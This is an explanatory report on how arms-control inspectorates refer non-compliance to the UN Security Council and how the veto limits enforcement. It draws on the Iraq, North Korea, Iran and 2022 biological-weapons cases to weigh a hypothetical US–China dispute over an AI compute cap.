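# Security Council referral and the veto in a US–China dispute over AI compliance

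## How does an inspectorate's finding reach the Security Council?

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states to which UN members have given primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members, and each can veto a substantive decision by voting against it. The other ten serve two-year terms. Several arms-control treaties connect to the Council through an inspectorate, an international body that checks whether states comply with an agreement. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for chemical weapons. A referral is an inspectorate's formal report to the Council that a state has not complied.

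People who propose international limits on artificial intelligence often take the IAEA as their model. Such limits would have to bind the United States and China, which both hold a veto in the Security Council. It is therefore unclear whether a multilateral AI regime could judge a dispute between them, or whether each would have to suspend its own obligations, withdraw, or settle matters directly with the other. No binding US–China agreement limiting AI was publicly known as of early December 2026, so claims about how such a regime would work are inferences from nuclear and chemical practice and from draft texts.

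### From the inspectors to the Board

Two documents govern how a nuclear inspection finding reaches the Security Council. The first is the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute of 1956. The second is INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements. Each state that has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons signs an agreement based on this template and accepts inspection of all its nuclear material in peaceful use.

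A finding usually starts when IAEA inspectors see a mismatch between a state's accounts and their own measurements, camera footage and satellite images, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A small inconsistency is a "discrepancy". If it involves roughly enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, it becomes a possible "anomaly" and goes to the Director General, who heads the agency. Denying inspectors access is also an anomaly. The state gets a chance to explain before anyone draws conclusions. The report adds that finding a hidden site usually takes intelligence capabilities the agency lacks, so tips from member states play a large part.

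North Korea's case went through every stage in about a year. In 1992 it submitted its first declaration of nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors found inconsistencies about how much plutonium it had separated. The agency gave it several chances that autumn to clear them up, got no satisfactory answer and asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused. In February 1993 the Director General took the refusal to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that votes on what inspectors find. The Board declared access "essential and urgent", using the wording of paragraph 18 of the standard agreement, which lets it demand immediate action even while the state contests the matter through dispute procedures. North Korea refused again. On 1 April 1993, although nobody had proved that plutonium had gone into a weapon, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and asked the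 Director General to report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board, where the first vote takes place. The Board's 35 member states have one vote each and decide such questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members, 24 states, make a quorum, so if exactly 24 attend and all of them vote, 13 votes are enough to refer a state to the Security Council. No member has a veto. The Statute also doesn't bar a Board member from voting on its own conduct unless the agency's General Conference has already suspended that member's rights, which takes a two-thirds majority and a recommendation from the Board.

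On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), 23 states voted for the resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had sponsored. China, Russia and Niger voted against it, and eight states abstained. China and Russia could not block the resolution in the Board, but either could have vetoed a substantive resolution in the Security Council.

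Whether the Board must report a violator is disputed. Article XII.C is worded as mandatory. The Board "shall" call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and "shall" report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Paragraph 19 of the standard agreement covers the less clear-cut case in which the agency cannot rule out that a state has diverted nuclear material to a forbidden purpose. In that case the Board "may" make the same report.

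Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues from the negotiating record that "may" was never meant to give the Board a choice about reporting. The drafters knew that the agency would rarely be able to prove diversion, since inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon, so they wrote paragraph 19 to let the Board act on unresolved suspicion. On this reading, the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. UNIDIR concludes from the same two texts that the Board has discretion over whether to report. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls the procedure clear and automatic, but only "in theory".

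UNIDIR's reading describes practice better, because the Board decides both whether to use the word "non-compliance" and when to report. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005 to 2008 came before the Board for failing to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board treated both cases as serious but did not call them "non-compliance", so the duty to report never arose. Carlson attributes both failures to problems such as poor training and weak regulators, and he thinks the Board is entitled to stop there if it is satisfied that no diversion has occurred. The Iranian case is harder to reconcile with a strict duty to report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026), but the resolution sending that finding to the Security Council came almost fifteen months later.

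### Referral clauses in other treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar chain with higher voting thresholds. Its inspectors belong to the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which supplies verified facts to two bodies of member states. The Executive Council handles daily business, and the Conference of the States Parties includes every member. Article XII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, allows the Conference to suspend a violator's rights and recommend collective measures to the members. It requires the Conference to bring cases of particular gravity to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the Executive Council can also go to either UN body directly.

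The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Under Article VI, any party that finds another in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a monitoring organisation and a referral clause in Article V, but it has not entered into force.

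| Treaty clause | Who can refer | Vote needed | Duty or option | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article XII.C | Board of Governors | Simple majority of those present and voting | Duty, once the Board finds non-compliance | All members, Security Council, General Assembly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Conference; the Executive Council can also refer under Article VIII | Conference: consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting. Executive Council: two-thirds of all its members | Duty for the Conference, in cases of particular gravity | Security Council, General Assembly |
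| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VI | Any party | None | Option | Security Council |
| Test-ban treaty, Article V (not in force) | Conference, or the Executive Council if urgent | Conference: consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting. Executive Council: two-thirds of all its members | Option | United Nations |

A biological-weapons complaint is the easiest of these to file, since one government can do it alone. It is also the weakest when it reaches the Security Council, because no independent body has checked the accusation. The chemical treaty goes furthest in stopping a minority from blocking fact-finding. If one party requests a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Trapp cites a legal commentary that explains the majority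 rules in general on similar grounds: suspected violations need quick decisions, and requiring consensus would make those decisions easy to block.

### What the Council may do with a report

A referral puts a document before the Council, and what the Council can do next depends on which chapter of the UN Charter it uses. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council acts mainly by recommendation. It may investigate a dispute, call on the parties to negotiate or go to arbitration, and recommend procedures or terms of settlement. It should take into account that legal disputes generally belong before the International Court of Justice.

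To use its coercive powers under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may ask the parties to accept provisional measures in the meantime (Article 40). It may then order sanctions, such as cutting trade, transport and communications (Article 41), and if it judges those inadequate, it may use armed force (Article 42). The Council can also create inspection powers that no treaty contains. In April 1991 it gave the IAEA a mandate in Iraq that went beyond Iraq's safeguards agreement, about three months before the IAEA's Board ruled on Iraq's compliance.

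Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member has agreed in advance to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. An IAEA Board resolution places no comparable obligation on the agency's other members.

Article 27 of the UN Charter sets the Council's voting rules. A procedural decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, from any members. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site on Council practice, cites resolution 2504 of 2020, which passed with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining. Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI and one related provision, so the requirement does not cover sanctions.

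A report can get a hearing at the Security Council and still lead nowhere, because a permanent member can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. Putting an item on the agenda, calling a meeting and inviting someone to brief the Council are all procedural, though they need nine votes if anyone objects. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) counts twelve proposals that went to a procedural vote between 2014 and February 2020. Six failed, and four passed with exactly nine votes. North Korea was added to the agenda through such a vote in December 2014. Neither the Charter nor the IAEA Statute sets a deadline for the Council to vote after a hearing, so it can lawfully meet on a referral and adjourn without voting.

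A dispute can also reach the Council without a referral, because Article 35 of the Charter lets any UN member bring one to its attention. The IAEA sends facts to the Council without a fresh referral as well. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran dated 4 June, went to the Board and the Security Council in parallel, at the Board's earlier request. A referral adds a judgment, by a body other than the accuser, that the accused state broke its obligations. But IntelliNews noted that the September 2026 referral of Iran imposed no new Council sanctions and that further substantive measures would face possible Russian and Chinese vetoes.

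### Fact-finding, adjudication and enforcement

This procedure involves three tasks, and the veto does not apply to all of them. Fact-finding establishes what happened, adjudication decides whether it broke the agreement, and enforcement imposes consequences.

At the IAEA, the inspectors and the Director General establish the facts, and no state votes on their report before it reaches the Board. The Board then judges the case and can find against a state on evidence well short of certainty. Carlson would apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, and would require a state that has failed to declare something to show an innocent reason. The standard agreement requires the Board to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The agreement sends most disputes to a three-member arbitral tribunal but exempts the Board's findings under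 paragraph 19, so a state cannot challenge them there.

So the judges here are governments, voting as governments. Iran's foreign ministry made that complaint in September 2026, when it called the resolution political and noted that about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support. Trapp finds the same mixture of judgment and politics in the chemical treaty, whose text is vague about who decides that a state has violated it. Some negotiators expected the Executive Council to decide, while others insisted that each government would judge for itself. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Executive Council has the power. If each government judged for itself, two large states that disagreed would have no common verdict to appeal to, and the vague text leaves some room for that outcome.

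Inspectorates are weakest at enforcement. The IAEA's Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties hurt a state that depends on the agency for technology but would hardly affect one that builds its own. Stronger measures that bind all states must come from the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them. The veto also covers the Council's own adjudication, since a determination under Article 39 is a substantive decision. It is a greater obstacle under the Biological Weapons Convention, because the Council would also have to order the investigation, and a permanent member could contest the fact-finding before it began.

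Another gap in the IAEA model is that the NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The United States and China, like the treaty's other three nuclear-weapon states, have voluntary agreements with the agency, and the standard template containing paragraph 19 was not written for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closer precedent for an agreement that would limit both countries, because its ban applies equally to every party.

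### A hypothetical AI case

Suppose that two rival powers, A and B, agree not to carry out any AI training run of more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and to declare all their large computing clusters to an inspectorate, of a kind that does not exist today. The inspectorate later reports an undeclared cluster in B with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for measuring clusters. A and B could be the United States and China in either order.

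Training time depends on the size of the cluster. One H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 100,000 of them could reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days at full speed. Real training runs fall well short of that, and at a third of full speed the job would take about five weeks.

The inspectors have found a building full of chips, but no training run. Failing to declare the cluster breaks the agreement whatever B did with it. Whether B also broke the cap depends on what the chips were doing, and chips that serve customers look much like chips that train a model. B might say that a ministry or a company forgot to file a form, roughly the kind of explanation the IAEA's Board accepted from South Korea and Egypt. A would answer that 100,000 processors are too many to overlook. If the agreement had a clause like paragraph 19, the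 inspectorate would not have to prove that the forbidden run took place. It would be enough that B could not rule it out.

If the regime copied the IAEA, the report would go from the inspectors to a director general and then to a policy organ in which A and B each had one vote. B could lose there, as China and Russia lost in the IAEA Board's vote on Iran. The finding would then go to the Security Council, where nine members could put it on the agenda over B's objection and hear the inspectors' evidence. If A or one of its allies then proposed a Chapter VII resolution ordering B to shut the cluster down, B would veto it, even if the other fourteen members voted in favour. The policy organ's verdict would still stand, but it would not oblige other states to act on it.

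## What has referral achieved against states without a veto?

Between 1991 and 2006 the IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iraq, Romania, North Korea (three times), Libya and Iran to the Security Council. It reported Syria in 2011, but the Council did not respond. It reported Iran again in September 2026. None of these states had a veto to block Council action, so referral should have had its best chance of working against them.

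On one reading of the record, referral worked only where the permanent members agreed or the state had already decided to comply. The test of this reading is how long the Council took to adopt a binding measure (a Chapter VII decision that the state had to obey) and whether the state then returned to compliance.

### Iraq, 1991

In Iraq's case, the Security Council imposed a binding measure before the referral. On 3 April 1991, just after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes (Resolution 687). It acted before inspectors had found a violation. According to Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, a study of how the IAEA reports non-compliance, the Council seems to have relied on member states' intelligence. It gave the job to the IAEA's Director General rather than to the agency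 as a whole, because Iraq sat on the agency's Board and the United States feared that Iraq and its supporters would disrupt decisions there.

IAEA inspectors went into Iraq in May and June 1991 and found undeclared nuclear work. In July the agency's Board found a state in non-compliance for the first time, by 31 votes to 1 (Iraq) with three abstentions. All five permanent members of the Security Council had co-sponsored the Board's resolution. The Council, which already knew the facts, adopted another resolution of its own in August.

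Iraq lost its nuclear weapons programme, though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took six years to be satisfied that it was gone. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed the country. The inspectors returned in November 2002 and left again in March 2003, ahead of the US-led invasion. The occupiers searched for hidden weapons and found none, and the Council ended its weapons-related sanctions in December 2010. Military defeat, sanctions and exceptional inspection powers ended the programme. The IAEA Board's referral added a formal finding to a case that the Council was already running.

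### Romania, 1992, and Libya, 2004

Romania and Libya reported themselves. In April 1992 Romania's new government discovered that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and it asked the IAEA for a special inspection. The agency's measure for a bomb is 8 kilograms, 80,000 times as much. The agency's Board did not vote, but on 17 June its chair asked the Director General to report the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes". The Council took no action. Findlay quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, a later Director General, who thought the new government mainly wanted to discredit the old one.

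Libya's violation was far more serious, since it had worked on uranium enrichment for more than a decade. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it would give up its banned weapons programmes, and reached a separate agreement with the United States and Britain on removing the equipment. On 10 March 2004 the Board found that Libya's past failures amounted to non-compliance, commended it for cooperating, and reported the case to the Council for information only. The Council responded in April with a presidential statement, a non-binding summary of its members' view. Libya sent weapons documents and most of its enrichment equipment to the United States, and by 2008 the agency considered the outstanding issues closed.

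Libya had chosen to disarm before the Board met, so the referral cannot explain that choice. It isn't obvious why the Board referred Libya but not South Korea, which also came forward and cooperated. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* criticises the Board for treating Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistently and warns of bad precedents.

### North Korea, 1993 to 2003

North Korea's refusal of a special inspection led the Board to find it in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, by 28 votes to 2. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. The evidence included American satellite images, which Board members had seen at a closed meeting that February. Findlay says this was the first time the Board had seen US intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake.

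The Council was divided. It issued a presidential statement on 8 April, and more than a month later it adopted Resolution 825, which "called upon" North Korea to comply but did not demand it, because China had opposed a demand. That November the General Assembly voted 140 to 1 to urge North Korea to cooperate, but its resolutions are not binding.

North Korea had announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision in June, one day before it was due to take effect, but still did not admit inspectors to the disputed sites. In spring 1994 it unloaded fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that kept the IAEA from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made. On 10 June the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Council again and cut off technical assistance, apart from medical projects. Three days later North Korea left the agency. Direct talks with Washington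 ended the crisis with the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

That bargain collapsed after October 2002, when the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Board reported the country to the Council for a third time on 12 February 2003, but the Council could not agree on what to do. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later, in Resolution 1718, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty.

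All five permanent members accepted Resolution 1718, but North Korea kept its weapons. It readmitted inspectors to Yongbyon in 2007 under an agreement reached in six-country talks, then expelled them in April 2009. UNIDIR recorded no inspection between then and 2020.

### Iran, 2002 to 2020

The first Iranian referral went further than the others because the permanent members stayed united for almost a decade. The case began with public reports in 2002 of undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran. The IAEA raised them with Tehran that September. ElBaradei visited in February 2003 and told the Board of his concerns in March.

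The case then stayed in Vienna for almost three years. The agency's written reports of June and August 2003 described "failures to report" and avoided the word "non-compliance". Findlay approves of this practice because it leaves inspectors to state the facts and makes governments responsible for the verdict, but it also caused delay. By November 2004 the agency had listed fifteen failures by Iran since 1985, according to Security Council Report's *UN IAEA Documents*. Iran agreed that month to suspend enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and the Board made its finding only after that arrangement had broken down. On 24 September 2005 the Board declared that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance, but it put off the decision to report them to the Security Council.

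The Board reported Iran to the Council on 4 February 2006. *Iran reported to U.N. Security Council*, a Wikinews article, gives the vote as 27 to 3, with Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstaining. Those figures account for all 35 Board members, so Russia and China voted in favour. Iran has maintained that the decision had no legal basis.

In July 2006 the Council legally required Iran to halt uranium enrichment (Resolution 1696), and in December it imposed its first sanctions (Resolution 1737). By 2013 it had adopted six resolutions on Iran, according to *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2013), a briefing for the US Congress. Iran kept enriching despite all six. Then in July 2015 it accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief, in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European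 Union.

The 2015 deal is the best result traceable to a referral. It came nine years and five months after the Board's report, and it relied on negotiation and economic pressure as well as on the Council. It also depended on continued support from the governments that made it. The United States left in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits, and in January 2020 it announced that it was no longer bound by any of them.

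### Iran again, 2018 to 2026

A second investigation, into uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, began in 2018. In June 2024 the Board censured Iran for not cooperating with that investigation. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) records 20 votes in favour, 12 abstentions and two votes against, from Russia and China.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost twenty years. DW reported a vote of 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Russia's envoy in Vienna said the resolution "didn't enjoy wide and convincing support", according to TASS's *IAEA Board of Governors passes anti-Iranian revolution*. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, and better centrifuges for its Fordow plant.

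Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The Director General's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes what followed. The agency withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November 2025, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran.

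Older UN sanctions had meanwhile returned without needing a new referral. Britain, France and Germany triggered the 2015 deal's snapback, a rule that restores lifted sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, and it took effect on 27 September 2025. When the Board did refer Iran, on 9 September 2026, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block pressure in the Council (Gauquelin and Zappei 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

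He was soon proved right. On 10 September Russia's ambassador told the Council that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft, backed by eleven members, that would have kept a panel of experts in place to monitor the sanctions. Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* reports their argument that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025 and the snapback was invalid, so the panel had no sanctions to monitor. Washington's deputy ambassador replied that the experts would have exposed forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*. The committee that oversees the sanctions had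 no chair and no experts.

The referral has not opened Iran's sites to inspectors either. In November, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged facilities until the war that began in February 2026 had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The Director General told the Board that the quarter's only inspections had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Before the strikes, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the agency counts as a significant quantity. Nobody outside Iran has verified it for a year and a half.

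Iran has made access conditional on the end of a war in which two states have bombed its nuclear sites, so its conduct in these months is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a referral in peacetime. The positions of Russia and China are easier to interpret, because both had turned against resolutions on Iran by June 2024, a year before the bombing began.

### Votes and delays

The table counts from the first sign of a violation that reached the IAEA or the Council to the first binding measure.

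| Referral | First evidence | Board vote (for–against–abstaining) | First binding measure | Time from evidence to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Intelligence reports, by April 1991 | 31–1–3 | April 1991 | None: the measure came 15 weeks before the referral |
| Romania, June 1992 | April 1992, self-reported | No vote | None | Not applicable |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Mid-1992 | 28–2–4 | October 2006 | About 14 years |
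| North Korea, June 1994 | Spring 1994 | Resolution adopted | October 2006 | About 12 years |
| North Korea, February 2003 | October 2002 | Resolution adopted | October 2006 | 4 years |
| Libya, March 2004 | December 2003, self-reported | Resolution adopted | None | Not applicable |
| Iran, February 2006 | September 2002 | 27–3–5 | July 2006; first sanctions in December 2006 | 3 years 10 months; 4 years 3 months to sanctions |
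| Iran, September 2026 | 2018 | 23–3–8 | No new measure by late November 2026 | About 8 years so far |

For Iran's first referral, 41 of the 46 months passed before the Board reported it to the Council. For North Korea, the Board took about ten months and the Council another thirteen and a half years. The Board was slow when governments wanted more evidence or more time to negotiate, and the Council was slow when its permanent members disagreed.

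These figures understate the delay because they start when a violation was detected rather than when it began. Iran's earliest failures on the agency's list were more than twenty years old when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. UNIDIR notes that standard inspections uncovered only two of the eight cases that reached the Board by 2011, those of North Korea and Egypt. Three states came forward themselves, and the cases of Iraq, Iran and Syria began with outside information.

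Findlay sees support for non-compliance findings shrinking from one case to the next and takes this as evidence that the Board has become more political. UNIDIR stresses that each of the same findings had an overwhelming majority. The June 2025 finding did not, with 19 of 35 members in favour, although 23 voted for the September 2026 referral.

### Did referral work only by agreement or consent?

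Given the veto, half of this claim is true by definition. More importantly, the permanent members' agreement was not enough to change a state's behaviour in these cases. They were united on Iraq, which disarmed after losing a war. North Korea kept its bomb despite their unity in October 2006. They were also united on Iran from 2006, but it accepted limits only when it had negotiated something in return.

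The part about consent holds for Romania and Libya, but both had decided to comply before the Board acted, so "worked" overstates the effect of referral. Referral did not restore compliance in any of the five states without a war, a separate bargain or a prior decision by the government. North Korea came closest to being an exception when it suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, a month after Resolution 825, but it still refused the inspection that had started the dispute.

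Five states are too small a sample for a firm conclusion. As Findlay notes, the contested cases that reach the Council are those that the inspectors and the Director General could not settle themselves, which makes referral look less effective than it may be. Some governments may also have quietly corrected their records to avoid a referral, and they would not appear in a list of referrals. Iran suspended enrichment in 2004 while it was trying to stay out of the Council, which suggests that the threat had some force.

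The two Iranian referrals allow a closer comparison because they involve the same accused state and the same agency. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006, when inspectors were still working there. Both voted against doing so in 2026, although inspectors could not see a stockpile close to weapons grade. The seriousness of the finding does not explain that change. Relations among the permanent members probably explain more of it, and a US–China dispute over AI would start from those relations.

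### Iran and the "IAEA for AI"

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the bombing of June 2025. He describes a body that would have access to the largest data centres and the chip supply chain, and that all parties would trust to care only about the facts. He thinks the IAEA largely has that kind of access and trust, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet he observes that "bombs are still falling."

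He does not reject the idea. He expects chips to be easier to track than nuclear material, because TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking and ASML alone supplies the most advanced machines for it. He also thinks governments share enough interests, such as keeping AI from going rogue or helping to make biological weapons, to agree on minimum standards and audit everyone against them. But he objects that an inspectorate cannot tell governments what to do about a state that does not want to follow the rules, or about a danger the rules leave out because the parties could agree only on the worst cases.

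Brundage adds a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure enriched uranium, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In AI, he expects the ten largest data centres to be fairly easy to follow and the top hundred or thousand much harder. It might be very difficult to learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up automated research. He also compares breakout times, the time a state needs to gain the forbidden capability once it decides to. The 2015 deal kept Iran's at about a year. For some specific change to an AI system, it could be hours or even seconds, though he grants that the most dangerous activities might take months.

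He partly answers this in his own essay, where he writes that the crisis might have been avoided if the 2015 deal had still been in force. If so, the inspectorate did not fail on its own, because the United States had left the deal under which it was doing its job. The case then shows the danger of losing such deals as much as the limits of inspectors. Iran is also an imperfect model for a rivalry between two veto holders. Stronger states bombed Iran when they distrusted its answers, and neither Washington nor Beijing could do that to the other without risking a nuclear war.

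The record supports his point about speed. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could finish a forbidden training run in about five weeks. Romania's case took about seven weeks to go from discovery to the Board, even though Romania had asked for the inspection. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up. That might make fact-finding much faster, but it would not shorten the time a case spends in the Council. In North Korea's first case, instant detection and an immediate vote by the Board would have saved about ten months out of fourteen years.

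## What happens when a veto holder is the accused or its protector?

In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in Ukrainian laboratories, and took the accusation through every step the treaty provides. This is the closest precedent for a US–China dispute over AI limits, because one veto holder asked the Security Council to investigate another. The comparison is limited, since Russia was at war with Ukraine and most of the states that spoke on the substance thought Russia had no case.

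### The biological weapons complaint of 2022

The Convention has no inspectors, so under Article V the parties are to consult each other when a problem arises. In June 2022 Russia sent Washington a set of questions, judged the answers insufficient and asked for a formal consultative meeting of all parties. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that only one such meeting had been held before. In 1997 Cuba had accused the United States of spreading insects to attack its crops, and the meeting on that accusation was inconclusive.

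The 2022 meeting took place in private from 5 to 9 September. Russia raised an American patent that it said could serve biological warfare, microbe collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone that could spray aerosols, and US Defense Department funding for Ukraine under a programme meant to reduce weapons threats. The United States and Ukraine answered in statements and technical presentations. Lentzos sorted the 90 participating states by what they said or submitted. Forty-two rejected the allegations, 12 took neither side, and 25 stayed silent. Eight, including China, backed Russia's use of the procedure and said it had left questions unanswered. Only Russia claimed that anyone had broken the treaty.

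The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. The states that had to agree included the accuser and both of the accused.

On 24 October Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, the first in the treaty's history. It attached a 310-page dossier that, according to Lentzos, contained the same information as the September submission. Russia also drafted a resolution to create a commission of inquiry of all fifteen Council members, so the accuser and one of the accused would both have sat on it. The commission would have had 28 days to report, and the draft did not say who would chair it or how it would gather evidence. A senior UN disarmament official told the Council that the organisation knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to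 investigate.

The Council voted on 2 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) gives the permanent members' votes and reasons:

| Permanent member | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The evidence in its complaint still needed clarification |
| China | For | Russia's questions at the September meeting had gone unanswered |
| United States | Against | The draft rested on disinformation and bad faith |
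| United Kingdom | Against | Unfounded accusations would undermine the Convention |
| France | Against | It had examined the evidence in detail and found the allegations unfounded |

All ten elected members abstained. Mexico said Russia had not supplied the evidence that Article VI requires, and Ghana wanted "a compelling prima facie case" before any investigation. Norway did not want to set a bad precedent for the article, and objected that the complaining state had also written the resolution.

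The Russian draft failed because it got only two of the nine votes it needed, not because of a veto. It would have failed even if the United States, Britain and France had all abstained. If it had received nine votes, the American vote against it would have been a veto. The vote is good evidence of how the Council treats a weak complaint against a permanent member, but it doesn't show how many elected members would have supported a strong one.

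The procedure would not have prevented the accused state from vetoing an investigation. A decision to investigate normally falls under Chapter VI, where parties to a dispute are supposed to abstain, but Russia and the United States both voted anyway. During the negotiations on the Convention, a proposal that the permanent members give up their veto over investigations had failed.

The United States had also rejected a draft protocol in 2001 that would have added declarations, site visits and an independent body to investigate suspected violations. After the 2022 vote, Brazil and India both called for a verification agreement. Such inspections might have let the United States clear itself without relying on its own word and its allies' votes. Russia took the accusation to the treaty's review conference that December, but the conference left it out of the final document. Lentzos points out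 that nothing stops Russia from starting the procedure again.

### Russia at the chemical weapons organisation

The OPCW has inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks. On 4 March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed by Soviet scientists, poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The British government blamed Russia and invited the OPCW to take its own samples. In April the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name who had used it, which was outside its task. Russia denied responsibility and asked the OPCW's Executive Council to support a joint British–Russian investigation. The proposal lost by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

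The Security Council discussed Salisbury without adopting anything, and Russia could have vetoed any resolution. Individual governments imposed the penalties. More than twenty countries expelled over a hundred Russian diplomats, and the United States added sanctions. The OPCW responded by tightening its rules. In November 2019 its members, including Russia, agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the treaty's list of the most strictly controlled chemicals.

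Russia's use of tear gas in Ukraine has produced a longer record. The Convention lets police use riot control agents such as the tear gas CS but forbids them as a method of warfare. Ukraine invited the OPCW's experts, who reported in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. For the first report, two laboratories separately found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench, according to the OPCW (2024). The second report, on the Dnipropetrovsk region, also found CS.

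None of this showed who had fired the grenades. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the technical secretariat told the Executive Council that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from", only to determine whether they had been found along the front line. Inspectors invited by one state can examine that state's trenches and laboratory samples, but they cannot question the other army.

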